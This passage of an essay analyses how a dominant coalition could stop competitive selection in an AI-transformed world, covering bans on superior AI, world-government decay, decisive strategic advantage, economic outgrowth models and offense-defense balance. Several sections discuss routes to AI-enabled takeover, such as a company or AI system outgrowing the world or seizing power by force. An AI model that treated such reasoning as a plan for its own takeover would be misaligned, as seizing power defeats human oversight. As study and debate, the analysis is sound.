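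A ban on superior AI has a different drawback, because the coalition has to obey it too. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant institution's AI would not have to be competitive, since the institution could prevent anyone from using anything better. It could therefore spend years studying how each system works before trusting it. But while the ban lasts, the institution's police, army and economy have to use inferior systems, a disadvantage that an outsider who secretly breaks the ban doesn't share.

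The authors find it implausible that any new technology would let a previously powerless faction overpower a dominant coalition. That is easy to accept if the coalition can adopt the technology as soon as it sees it, but harder if the coalition has forbidden itself to use the technology because it can't control it. Such a coalition doesn't need outsiders' consent, but it does need universal coverage for this one activity, because it has to catch every serious attempt to build superior AI, however small the group behind it.

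A new technology could also make the institution's goals conflict. For example, an institution might want to keep power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs and inventions alone. If an invention made the population want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these goals.

### Selection inside the coalition

Defeating every outsider doesn't end competition among the coalition's members. If two members start with equal resources and one grows a percentage point faster each year, it will hold about 73% of their combined resources after a century and 95% after three centuries. A member that quietly relaxes the common rules would gain this kind of advantage. The coalition would then drift toward the result it formed to prevent, with its own members in place of the outsiders.

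Bostrom would have a stable alliance apply his tax policies to its own members and perhaps ban creating the most dangerous types of agent. The alliance would not have to forbid all experiments, because it could step in later if one turned out badly. This extends the argument for dominance from outsiders to insiders, and it has the same weakness, because the alliance has to notice a bad experiment before it becomes too strong to stop.

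Selection might also weaken without any regulation. Finnveden and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems will be equally good at gathering resources whatever their ultimate goals are, in which case competition would not favor some goals over others. A system whose goal is to fill a galaxy with concert halls could spend its first thousand years accumulating resources as efficiently as one whose only goal is to copy itself, and build the halls afterwards.

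This would help with goals that can wait, but many of the things Bostrom fears losing are ways of living in the meantime. Someone who spends today playing music or talking with friends gives up some output, however good her AI systems are, so she would still need the taxes and subsidies.

Inspections can make a member easier to restrain than an outsider, but they may not be enough if the member is very strong. In an alliance of three equal powers, two might not be able to discipline the third without a ruinous war. The three could avoid this by giving a common institution enough force to overcome any member, but they would then have something close to a world government. The line between an alliance and a single government is not sharp. Assadi isn't sure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789.

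### If the dominant power turns bad

Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. He notes that when an ordinary state ruins its economy or oppresses its people, other states limit the damage. They may overtake or invade it. Its people may emigrate, foreign technology may reach it, and happier societies abroad may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would happen under a bad singleton.

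Others have made parts of the same argument. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* stresses that people harmed by a world government could not leave it. A 2005 Econlib blog post describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. To last, a regime has to raise successors who still believe in it, but contact with the free world demoralizes them, and shutting that world out leaves the regime dangerously far behind. The post therefore sees great danger in any technology that solves the problem of succession and in any movement toward world government. An AI-run institution without rivals would combine both dangers, since AI systems don't have to age or die.

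A dominant coalition that left harmless outsiders alone would keep some of these protections. Weak outsiders could not invade or overtake it, but they could take in emigrants, invent things and show that another way of life works. This is an advantage over putting everyone under the same full set of rules, but an insecure one. The outsiders would be free only as long as the coalition permitted it, and they could lose that freedom just when people most needed somewhere to go. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies inside its borders, but their freedom would also depend on its permission.

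The economist Robin Hanson also asks, in Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, whether global governance would decay with age. Large software systems do, because each change makes their parts more dependent on each other, until further changes become so expensive that people start over. Legal systems also become more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. When outside threats weaken, insiders are also freer to fight over the spoils. Hanson thinks others have neglected this consideration, but leaves open whether world government resembles a decaying firm or a thriving industry. He wonders whether keeping such a government simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

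Not all of his examples point to collapse. He notes that old firms grow more slowly than young ones but don't die at a higher rate. Slow growth seriously handicaps a firm with competitors, but a dominant institution would have none. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident about stability on Earth for millions of years because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. An institution might therefore become rigid and unimaginative and still dominate everyone else. If decay did break it up, competitive selection would start again among the fragments.

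Hanson's second worry is that a central power might destroy everything through one bad decision. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, on Overcoming Bias, he compares such a power to a person who must go a thousand months in a row without once being in a suicidal mood. A government with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making a fatal decision would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000. In a decentralized world, other powers would take over the place and resources of one that destroyed itself.

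A reader's comment under the post replies that governments have safeguards against sudden moods, such as elections spread over several years. These lower the yearly risk, but any fixed yearly risk adds up to a large one over a long enough period. A stronger reply comes from Hanson's own example of nuclear weapons. Decentralization is safer only when the damage stays local, because if a single power can bring down civilization along with itself, more independent powers mean more chances for one of them to do it.

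The third worry is about a world government that works well. Hanson doubts that existing forms of government could manage a whole world for long. But in *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he considers futarchy, his proposal to choose policies based on what betting markets predict about measurable goals. A world futarchy that had to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals, while its population lived comfortably but shrank toward extinction.

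An institution probably can't be both too decayed to survive and too competent to remove, so these worries should not simply be added together. The last worry, that the institution could not be removed, is the hardest for a defender of dominance to answer, because the abilities that let a coalition suppress rivals would also protect it from people trying to correct its mistakes. Both Bostrom and Finnveden's group suggest letting the inhabitants change course, for example by voting. This would depend on the founders designing the enforcers to obey the vote even when it goes against them.

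### Whether suppression is a form of coverage

Dominance is a clear alternative to universal membership because it does not require everyone's consent. It is much closer to universal coverage by jurisdiction. If a coalition monitors an outsider and reliably stops it from using forbidden practices, the outsider is subject to the rules whether it accepts them or not. Finnveden's dominant institution would cover everyone in this sense, at least for weapons.

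Dominance and universal coverage still differ before the coalition uses its power. A coalition with 95% of the world's resources might be able to defeat everyone else but choose to leave them alone, in which case it would be dominant without covering them. Bostrom's argument about selection doesn't rule out this policy, provided the coalition acts before its lead becomes too small. Waiting saves money, gives outsiders less reason to resent the coalition and preserves places people can move to.

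The coalition may wait too long to act. Another year's delay would usually do very little harm, and attacking a peaceful neighbor because it might be dangerous in a century would look monstrous to many members. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this difficulty by assuming an institution that is determined to keep its power. A coalition of human governments would have to renew that determination in every generation. It could agree in advance to intervene if an outsider passed a set limit, such as a share of the world's computing power, but its members would still have to follow through.

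A coalition could use different policies for different threats. It could enforce a few rules on everybody, covering weapons of mass destruction and the most advanced AI, because even a small violator might cause a catastrophe. It could wait to deal with slower threats, such as an outsider's faster economic growth, until they approached the agreed limit. Outsiders would keep their own languages, laws and working hours. They would probably resist inspections, though, so the coalition would need enough power to impose them.

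## How large the margin of power must be

The margin of power a coalition needs depends on what it wants to do. A coalition strong enough to inspect unwilling outsiders may still be much too weak to conquer them. The usual standard is the decisive strategic advantage described in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is very demanding because it requires the ability to take over the whole world. An actor with that ability has the advantage even if it would never use it.

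### Stopping others instead of ruling them

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a narrower test. An actor passes if it can stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own, might plausibly be willing to do so, and can keep developing technology in the meantime. Pimpale argues that an actor who could do this permanently would eventually dominate the world, so the test doesn't require showing that it could conquer its rivals today.

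He includes willingness because a weapon that its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage. His example is an engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might release it but a democracy would not, so only the terrorist group could gain a decisive advantage from it. Coalitions that form to protect something they value will probably have many members with such scruples. American leaders had them in the early Cold War, when they declined to exploit a nuclear lead that some of their generals wanted to use.

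A coalition could pass the test without fighting. Pimpale thinks an enforceable treaty could be enough if it set up a joint international AI project and severely punished countries that broke away. The countries leading the project would then hold the advantage together. He also distinguishes capabilities that still work when everyone knows about them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that rivals could neutralize if they found out, such as a hidden swarm of drones. Rivals can back down from a threat they know about before anyone carries it out, but a secret weapon has no effect until someone uses it. A coalition of many governments would struggle to keep secrets, so it would have to rely mostly on open threats.

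Halting competitive selection requires dominance over outsiders, which is less than world domination. Pimpale's test comes closer to this standard, but it is too weak in one respect. Outsiders with inferior technology can still grow faster than the coalition, for example by working longer hours or saving more of their income, and a ban on better technology would not stop them. The test is also too strict, because a coalition that has given up a technology does not need to keep developing it as long as it can prevent everyone else from doing so.

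### Why a share of world output does not settle the matter

Economic output is a poor guide to who can coerce whom, though it is the easiest form of power to measure. Assadi says it is unclear how large an economic gap world conquest requires. He thinks a coalition with 5% of world output might have considerable leverage over one with the other 95% if the smaller coalition had nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could devastate Seoul with artillery. A coalition could therefore have twenty times an outsider's output and still be deterred from invading it.

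Britain seems to be a counterexample, since it became powerful by growing. In Assadi's figures, the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world GDP to about 15%, and from political marginality to a leading diplomatic and military position. But at 15%, its output was still less than a fifth of the rest of the world's combined. Britain could lead with so small a share because the rest of the world never acted together. A coalition can likewise manage with a smaller margin of power as long as outsiders stay divided. Even so, Britain's lead did not stop other countries from industrializing.

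Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration in the future might take a country from about 15% of world GDP, roughly where he puts the United States or China, to "say, 95%". That would be a much bigger change than Britain's. When Britain went from 1% to 15%, the ratio of its GDP to the rest of the world's grew about 17-fold. The same growth would take a country from 15% to about 75%, a margin of three to one. Reaching 95%, a margin of nineteen to one, would require the ratio to grow about 108-fold. A repeat of Britain's rise would therefore be enough if the coalition needs a margin of three to one, but would fall well short if it needs nineteen to one.

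### How a two-to-one lead becomes a hundred to one

In the usual picture of economic growth, a relative lead does not grow by itself. If one economy is twice the size of another and both grow at 3% a year, the first will still be twice as large in a thousand years. Tom Davidson considers what could change this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

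Davidson first argues that if AI and robots could do all the work, the growth rate would rise as the economy expanded. Today, spending more output can't add much labor, because raising and training people takes decades. But output could be spent on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

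Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its own size. In the simplest version, with Y for output and t for time,

dY/dt = Y²,

which has the solution Y(t) = Y0/(1 − Y0·t), where Y0 is output at the start. If one economy starts at 1 and the other at 0.5, this happens:

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 to 1 |
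| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 to 1 |

Both economies grow by the same equation, and the larger one does not slow the smaller one. At t = 1 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so some physical limit must slow it down first. How far ahead it gets depends on how late that happens. Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of world GDP. He thinks an economy near the limits of technology could plausibly double in weeks.

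This kind of growth would also change how restraint affects a coalition's lead. Under ordinary exponential growth, a coalition that grows even slightly more slowly than outsiders keeps losing its share of world output. But suppose its rules reduce its growth in the equation above by a fraction s, so that its output follows dY/dt = (1 − s)Y². It then grows faster than the outsiders whenever (1 − s)R is greater than 1, where R is the ratio of its output to theirs. A coalition with twice the outsiders' output could give up 40% of its growth and still increase its lead. If its rules halved its growth, it would need more than twice their output, or more than two-thirds of the world total. Below that threshold, the outsiders would grow faster than the coalition, and the gap would shift in their favor much faster than under exponential growth. A coalition that expected growth to speed up would therefore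 have good reason to get above the threshold before it did.

### Trade and copying

The equation treats each economy as if it traded with nobody and learned from nobody. Davidson works through both problems.

When countries trade with each other, their growth is more like that of a single economy. The United States has about 25% of world GDP, so if it cut itself off, the countries with the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc that wants to outgrow everyone else therefore has to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share if it led on AI. He estimates that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, less than Assadi's figures imply, and that a similar increase would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

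No country makes everything it needs, and the machines that print advanced computer chips come from a single Dutch company, ASML. Breaking off trade suddenly would hurt everyone, but if it cut every country's output by two-thirds, the leader would keep the same share of world output. Davidson thinks a leader with more than half of world output might threaten to break off trade to get deals that preserved its lead, or might separate its economy gradually. If output were doubling every few weeks or months, the lost growth could seem minor.

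Davidson worries more about copying. Countries behind the leader can imitate technology that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States. The Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 drew on training techniques that American companies had developed. Davidson says that when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, the performance graph it published was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its output, and those who buy exported robots can take them apart.

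Many firms would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. American AI systems would be most productive alongside workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI systems to make better robots with German machines. The robots are then in Germany, where they build the next generation. If several American companies compete to sell this service, the German manufacturers may keep most of the profit.

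Davidson concludes the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it tried hard to stop technology from spreading and coordinated the effort well. Its government would have to block sales that would make the country richer. He doubts the United States would do this to fellow democracies, unless a small group had seized power and controlled the economy through obedient AI systems. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is most uncertain about this part, because nobody knows how fast technology will spread after AGI.

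A restraining coalition has an advantage that an ordinary leader lacks, because outsiders can't copy a technology the coalition has decided not to develop, though they can still copy everything else. If the coalition relies on better chips or weapons to control outsiders, it has to guard that technology and give up the income from selling it, which adds to its cost of restraint.

Outgrowing outsiders could also make coalition members afraid of each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to start. He thinks a shared ideology could reassure them. He also thinks a single country would avoid the problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from splitting off. An alliance has no such government, so its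 members would need binding commitments to each other before they tried to outgrow anyone.

Davidson's second argument is about resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that took control of most of the rest would have an enormous economic lead. A country with 60% of world GDP might be able to take only 60% of these resources, and so not increase its share. It could take more if the first to arrive had a lasting advantage, but Davidson leaves open whether they would. Even a proportional split could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country produced 90% of world output because it had better technology, it would expect others to catch up once there was nothing left to invent. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system by then, others could match its technology and still produce less.

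### Which leads last

Davidson's equation assumes that the larger side pulls ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) uses a model in which a lead can grow or fade. He calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if it reinforces itself so that, barring a large shock, no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. Such an advantage is not the same as the power to coerce, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance leads to political or military dominance.

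The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it on. Some versions also include a gap in other capital. The leader gets an outside boost that lasts between three months and two years. After that, the gaps grow or shrink according to how they affect each other.

If hardware is plentiful, only two equations determine whether the lead lasts. With x for the gap in quality and z for the gap in use, and with some of Sytsma's symbols simplified, they are

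dx/dt = a·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + b·z.

The numbers a and b show what each gap does when left alone. They are negative if the follower tends to catch up. β measures how much a bloc's AI improves because the bloc uses it more, and ρ how much better AI leads to wider use. The lead can become self-reinforcing in three ways:

- Better AI helps to build better AI, so that a is positive and the quality gap feeds itself. Sytsma compares this to an intelligence explosion.
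- Use and quality drive each other faster than the follower catches up. When a and b are both negative, this happens if βρ is greater than ab.
- Hardware is scarce, but the leader spends its extra income on more of it. The hardware allows wider use, which improves the AI and brings in more income.

Two of Sytsma's cases illustrate the second condition. In one, a and b are both −0.2, which would otherwise let the follower catch up fairly quickly, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81, well above ab at 0.04. In the other, a and b are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead disappears because βρ is 0.005, below ab at about 0.06.

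Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The two blocs converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. At that point, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's total income. The remaining runs also diverged, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer initial boost made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how often the blocs converged.

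These proportions depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so by construction it was positive, meaning that AI quality reinforced itself, in about five-eighths of the runs. He explains that the upper end of the range has no historical precedent. It rests on estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress and on an assumption that a quarter of the speed-up would survive copying. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive a. The gap reached that size in nearly 80% of the runs in which quality reinforced itself and in about 5% of the others. So in this model, an extreme lead depends almost entirely on whether better AI speeds up the leader's research faster than the follower can copy the results.

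The model also assumes that catching up doesn't get easier as the gap widens. Sytsma says that if it did, many leads that grow without limit in the model would level off, though possibly at a very large gap.

He then tested whether the follower could still limit the gap once the leader was five times richer. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its expansion of hardware. Another, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a strong or medium version of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

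| Policy | Quality reinforces itself | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Denial, medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |
| Containment, medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs. Where quality reinforced itself, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, but its success rate fell quickly the longer the follower waited. Sytsma concludes that the timing of an intervention may matter more than its strength.

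A restraining coalition could become the follower if it let an outsider grow for too long. In the simulations, the poorer bloc can impose export controls and supply restrictions on a bloc five times richer. Sytsma doesn't ask how it would do so or how the richer bloc would respond. The percentages are therefore probably optimistic for a coalition that has already lost its lead, and they strengthen the case for limiting outsiders' growth to well below parity.

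### Leads measured in months

People also measure leads in time, saying, for example, that one developer is a year ahead of another. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a fairly short lead could be decisive even if AI progress was gradual and many groups contributed to it. He restated the argument and then withdrew an important part of it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021).

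He assumes that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has plausibly been enough to defeat the rest of the world. At 10 times the speed, a three-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times, about four months. Leads of that size are fairly common today, so if a leading group could keep one for a few years, it might be able to take over the world.

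Kokotajlo had wrongly assumed that keeping a lead would be easy. He had not distinguished between a lead in ideas and a lead in time. Suppose a group has 300 ideas that nobody else knows, and its rivals come up with 100 ideas a year, so the group is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rivals find 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put the group less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000 secret ideas.

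If every group kept all its ideas secret, the leader would collect new ones faster than the others, and its lead in time would stay the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars speeding up on a ramp to a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, however, most of its acceleration comes from a source its rivals share, like a wind that pushes both cars equally, and its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

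The growth example shows why the choice of measure matters. The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, always one unit of time behind, but the ratio between them rises from 2 to more than 100. A coalition that has to overpower outsiders should care about the ratio, so a constant lead in time can give it a growing advantage. A reader of the review made a similar point by asking whether the ability to take over depends on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo thought it might, and called his own model "a bit janky".

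Leaks and spying could shorten a lead further. He had expected them to speed up less than AI research, because people still have to change jobs, recruit informants and win trust at the usual pace. He still thinks this slower pace will help the leader but isn't sure it will help enough. It should help most against rivals who have to study stolen designs without comparable AI, since those with nearly as good AI could speed up their copying too.

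A group that keeps its inventions to itself also gives up the money it could earn by selling them. It may attract investors and talented staff because people know it is ahead, and it may persuade governments to hinder its competitors. But the faster the economy grows, the more income the group gives up.

These replies are strongest against the idea that one company could outrun everyone. Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had doubted Kokotajlo's argument, accepted that a major world power could pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo suspects that 30% of the strategically relevant research would be enough for a single corporation with that share at the start of a transition lasting several years. He also admits he is confused, because his corrected model makes takeovers look difficult, but history contains many sudden ones.

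A restraining coalition with most of the world's researchers would produce most of the progress itself, which would help it stay ahead, but it would also have far more people to keep quiet. A million researchers in forty countries may not be able to keep a secret that a thousand in one company can. A broad coalition should therefore rely more on its size and its control of hardware than on staying ahead in ideas.

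### Conquest, denial and endurance

The figures above concern different tasks, so they can't be combined into a single required margin. Conquering outsiders, denying them a technology, and continuing to deny it for generations each require a different amount of power.

One comment on Kokotajlo's review suggests that an AI system with resources worth more than half of world GDP could probably take over by direct military force, so any cleverer method should need less. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since South Korea's twenty-to-one economic advantage has not been enough to make invading the North attractive. An economic majority might defeat opponents who can only fight with what they produce, but if opponents can retaliate after losing, there may be no economic margin that makes conquest worthwhile.

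Denial can require much less. If an outsider needs a huge data center, a coalition can damage it or cut off its chips without occupying the country. Pimpale notes that AI development is currently quite vulnerable to cyberattack and physical attack, so a country can sabotage a rival's project fairly easily. If so, the weaker side may be able to deny AI to the stronger one, and the required margin could be below one to one. Two powers building advanced AI could then stop each other, and neither would pass Pimpale's test. A coalition that has given up the technology has no such project for outsiders to attack, but it would still have to fear other kinds of retaliation.

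The margin for denial rises as the technology gets cheaper and easier to hide. It also depends on how fast a small outsider can grow. Davidson considers a company that has a temporary monopoly on advanced AI and controls $1 trillion of factories and machines, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its machines could copy themselves once a month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, so a margin of 400 to one would give everyone else less than nine months to react. Davidson would bet against such fast copying immediately after AGI and estimates a doubling time of about a year. At that rate, the rest of the world would have more than eight years if its own stock of machines didn't grow. He thinks it is plausible but unlikely that a company could outgrow the world.

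A coalition that wants to remain able to intervene for a long time must start with a larger margin of power than denial requires. Under ordinary exponential growth, if its margin shrinks by 1% a year, it must start with about seven times the margin it will need after 200 years. If denial takes three times the outsiders' power, the coalition must start with about 96% of all power, but if denial takes only half their power, it can start with about 79%. A coalition that plans to wait therefore gains a great deal from choosing rules it can enforce with little power.

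A coalition that intervenes from the start doesn't face this countdown as long as it keeps outsiders from growing faster than it does, but it has to pay for enforcement every year. Suppose, for illustration, that policing outsiders costs the coalition half as much as the outsiders produce. This would take less than 3% of the coalition's output with a margin of nineteen to one, but about 17% with a margin of three to one, in addition to whatever the coalition loses by following its own rules. A coalition could therefore have enough power to stop outsiders this year but be unable to afford enforcement for a century.

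## How the offense-defense balance changes the answer

Whether a coalition with three times an outsider's resources can conquer it depends largely on the offense-defense balance. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) reports that in 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the balance both by how much an attacker's spending achieves compared with a defender's and by how much a side gains from moving first. Most later writers use the term only for the comparison of spending and treat the advantage of striking first separately.

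In 1995 Sean Lynn-Jones expressed the offense-defense balance as the ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's at which the attacker wins. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on its defense, the balance is 3:1. If outsiders fight together and the coalition can use all its strength against them, the coalition needs the same ratio of power to conquer them. At 3:1 it needs 75% of all power, and at 10:1 about 91%.

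No single ratio covers everything a coalition might want to do, however. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that a balance holds only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. People often confuse three objectives:

- Taking territory means defeating the forces that hold it and then staying.
- Destroying what is there requires no occupation. A missile can wreck a data center in a city that no army could enter.
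- Holding one's own means keeping enough land, people and institutions to go on living as one chooses.

Nuclear weapons made destruction much easier, but they also made it much harder to conquer anyone who has them. A country that can't stop a single incoming missile may still avoid conquest because it can fire back. A community that wants to be left alone has a strong defense if it can keep others from conquering it, whether through walls, distance or threats.

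### Living beside faster competitors

A community that can defend itself against anyone doesn't need a coalition. It can have small families or spend half the week on music without losing what it has to faster-growing neighbors. Assadi says that with a strong enough defensive advantage, the problem no longer requires collective action. Nobody has to persuade the last holdout to join, or build a force that can overpower the rest of the world and hope it stays in good hands.

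If this is right, Bostrom's 2004 case for a singleton has a gap. With strong defenses, a power that restrains itself could become marginal and stay that way indefinitely, with its people and laws intact.

Peace might also require few arms. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is then difficult and small forces are enough to deter it.

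Assadi's possible precedent is the Andamanese, whose isolation he counts as a strong defensive advantage in effect. Some of them still live as hunter-gatherers.

But the islanders did not create this protection and had no way to preserve it. It lasted until other people built better ships. Those who still live apart can do so largely because India keeps visitors away, so they depend on the restraint of a far stronger power. The example shows that a community can stay out of a competition for thousands of years if nobody can reach it, but it is much weaker evidence about communities whose competitors live nearby.

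### How long a fixed advantage lasts

Assadi requires the defensive advantage to be stable as well as strong. Even a stable ratio only buys time if the community keeps growing more slowly than its neighbors. Let r be the number of times a community's own resources that an attacker needs to defeat it. Let R0 be the community's resources at the start divided by those of everyone who might attack it, and c the yearly growth it gives up. By the same reasoning as for a passive coalition, the community can hold out for

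T = ln(r·R0)/c.

Suppose an attacker needs r times a defender's resources to win, and a community with 10% of the world's resources faces the other 90% while growing one percentage point a year more slowly. If r is 3, the community is already too weak to defend itself. It can defend itself for about 11 years if r is 10, about 240 years if r is 100, and about 470 years if r is 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in r adds about 230 years.

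To ignore its competitors forever, a community needs defenses that no number of attackers can overwhelm. Garfinkel and Dafoe's work suggests how such defenses might be possible.

### Why more spending can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the offense-defense balance often changes when both sides increase their spending in the same proportion. More spending favors the attacker at first and the defender later, which they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. On Lynn-Jones's definition the balance should stay the same, because $6 million against $2 million is the same three-to-one ratio as $3 million against $1 million.

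Attackers can go around a wall that covers half a border, so a wall that covers the whole border is worth much more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better if both sides had been able to invest twice as much.

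Another model describes an invasion in which the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly along the front. The attacker masses its troops at a few points. To break through, it needs several times the defender's strength at one of them. A traditional rule of thumb is three to one. Only so many troops can usefully crowd into one place, however.

When both armies are small, the defenders are spread so thinly that a concentrated attack gets through. As both armies grow, the force that gets through also grows for a while. But because the front has a fixed length, the defender eventually has enough troops everywhere to deny the attacker the local superiority it needs.

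Suppose the front has ten points with room for 9,000 attackers at each, and the attacker needs more than a three-to-one advantage. The defender can then hold the line with 30,000 troops, 3,000 at each point. An attacker with 90,000 troops can attack every point at once and fail at all of them. An attacker with a million troops does no better, because only 90,000 can fight at a time. A community in this position would have to maintain 30,000 troops, but it would not need more as its neighbors grew richer.

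But the model covers only a single battle, and a real army of a million could attack repeatedly until it wore the defenders down. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that adding more rounds would not usually change the overall pattern, but they have not explored this in depth. New technology could also let a smaller force break through, or let more attackers fight at the same point. A community could trust its defenses for centuries only if military technology stopped producing surprises. If technology eventually levels off, as Assadi observes it may, selection would have time to take full effect, but defenders would also have time to fix their weaknesses.

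### What a secure border leaves out

Defense protects only what a group already holds. If a community is perfectly safe but grows slowly, faster groups will get most of whatever nobody owns yet, including the resources of space. So the community's share of the world can shrink even if it keeps everything it owns.

Strong defenses also protect outsiders from the coalition. If a neighbor fills its own land with unconscious workers, the coalition can't readily invade to stop it. So where conquest and destruction are both hard, what a coalition needs depends on its aim. To preserve its own way of life, it needs only a secure border and a government that can control competition at home. To stop harmful practices everywhere, it needs every competitor to join, willingly or under economic pressure, because it can't compel them by military force.

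A coalition that wants worldwide rules therefore has an incentive to establish them before defenses become strong, and any outsider that sees this has an equally strong incentive to build defenses first.

A group with values that make it less competitive would also have to survive until defense became strong. Assadi describes a strategy in which the group competes as hard as everyone else until it is safe, then turns to what it values. This might require people to give up consumption now for benefits far in the future, and Assadi is unsure that they would. If the group values concerts, for example, the income it spends on them now will leave it with less to defend when the safe period begins. But if it saves everything, it may no longer care about concerts after many generations of competition.

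### Where conquest is easy

If an attacker needs little more than equal strength to win, no community can safely ignore its neighbors. A coalition with 60% of all power outmatches everyone else combined by one and a half to one, which might be enough to conquer them. It would need neither their consent nor the overwhelming lead that people usually associate with world domination.

The coalition's own members would be vulnerable too. Suppose it has 90% of all power, split among 30 members with 3% each, and one outsider has the remaining 10%. Together the members are nine times as strong as the outsider, but the outsider is more than three times as strong as any one of them. Even if the balance favored defenders 3:1, the outsider could defeat them one by one if help came slowly. To use its combined strength, the coalition needs forces that can move quickly under a common command.

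Waiting also becomes dangerous when attacking is easy. Garfinkel and Dafoe summarize Jervis's argument that easier attacks make states feel more threatened by one another and more inclined to attack preventively. A coalition might plan to leave outsiders alone until they reach an agreed share of the world's resources. But an outsider that knows about the limit and how easy it is to attack may strike before reaching it.

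Some scholars doubt that easier attacks always make things worse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, the worst outcome comes when offense has an intermediate advantage, because states need heavy armaments to deter each other and the wars that do occur are large. When offense has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker, smaller and cheaper. In the intermediate case, a coalition would have to pay for large armies as well as the costs of its own rules, so outsiders that spent less of their output on defense could catch up sooner.

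A defensive invention can make conquest easier. Assadi considers what would happen if blocking nuclear missiles suddenly became easy. If only one nuclear power could do it, it might be able to conquer the world, because no one could strike back. If every country could do it, the one with the best conventional weapons might be able to conquer the rest. So a coalition has to ask what threat each defense would cancel and who relies on that threat for protection, rather than assume that progress in defensive technology will let everyone live in peace.

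### Where a few people can destroy a great deal

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough.

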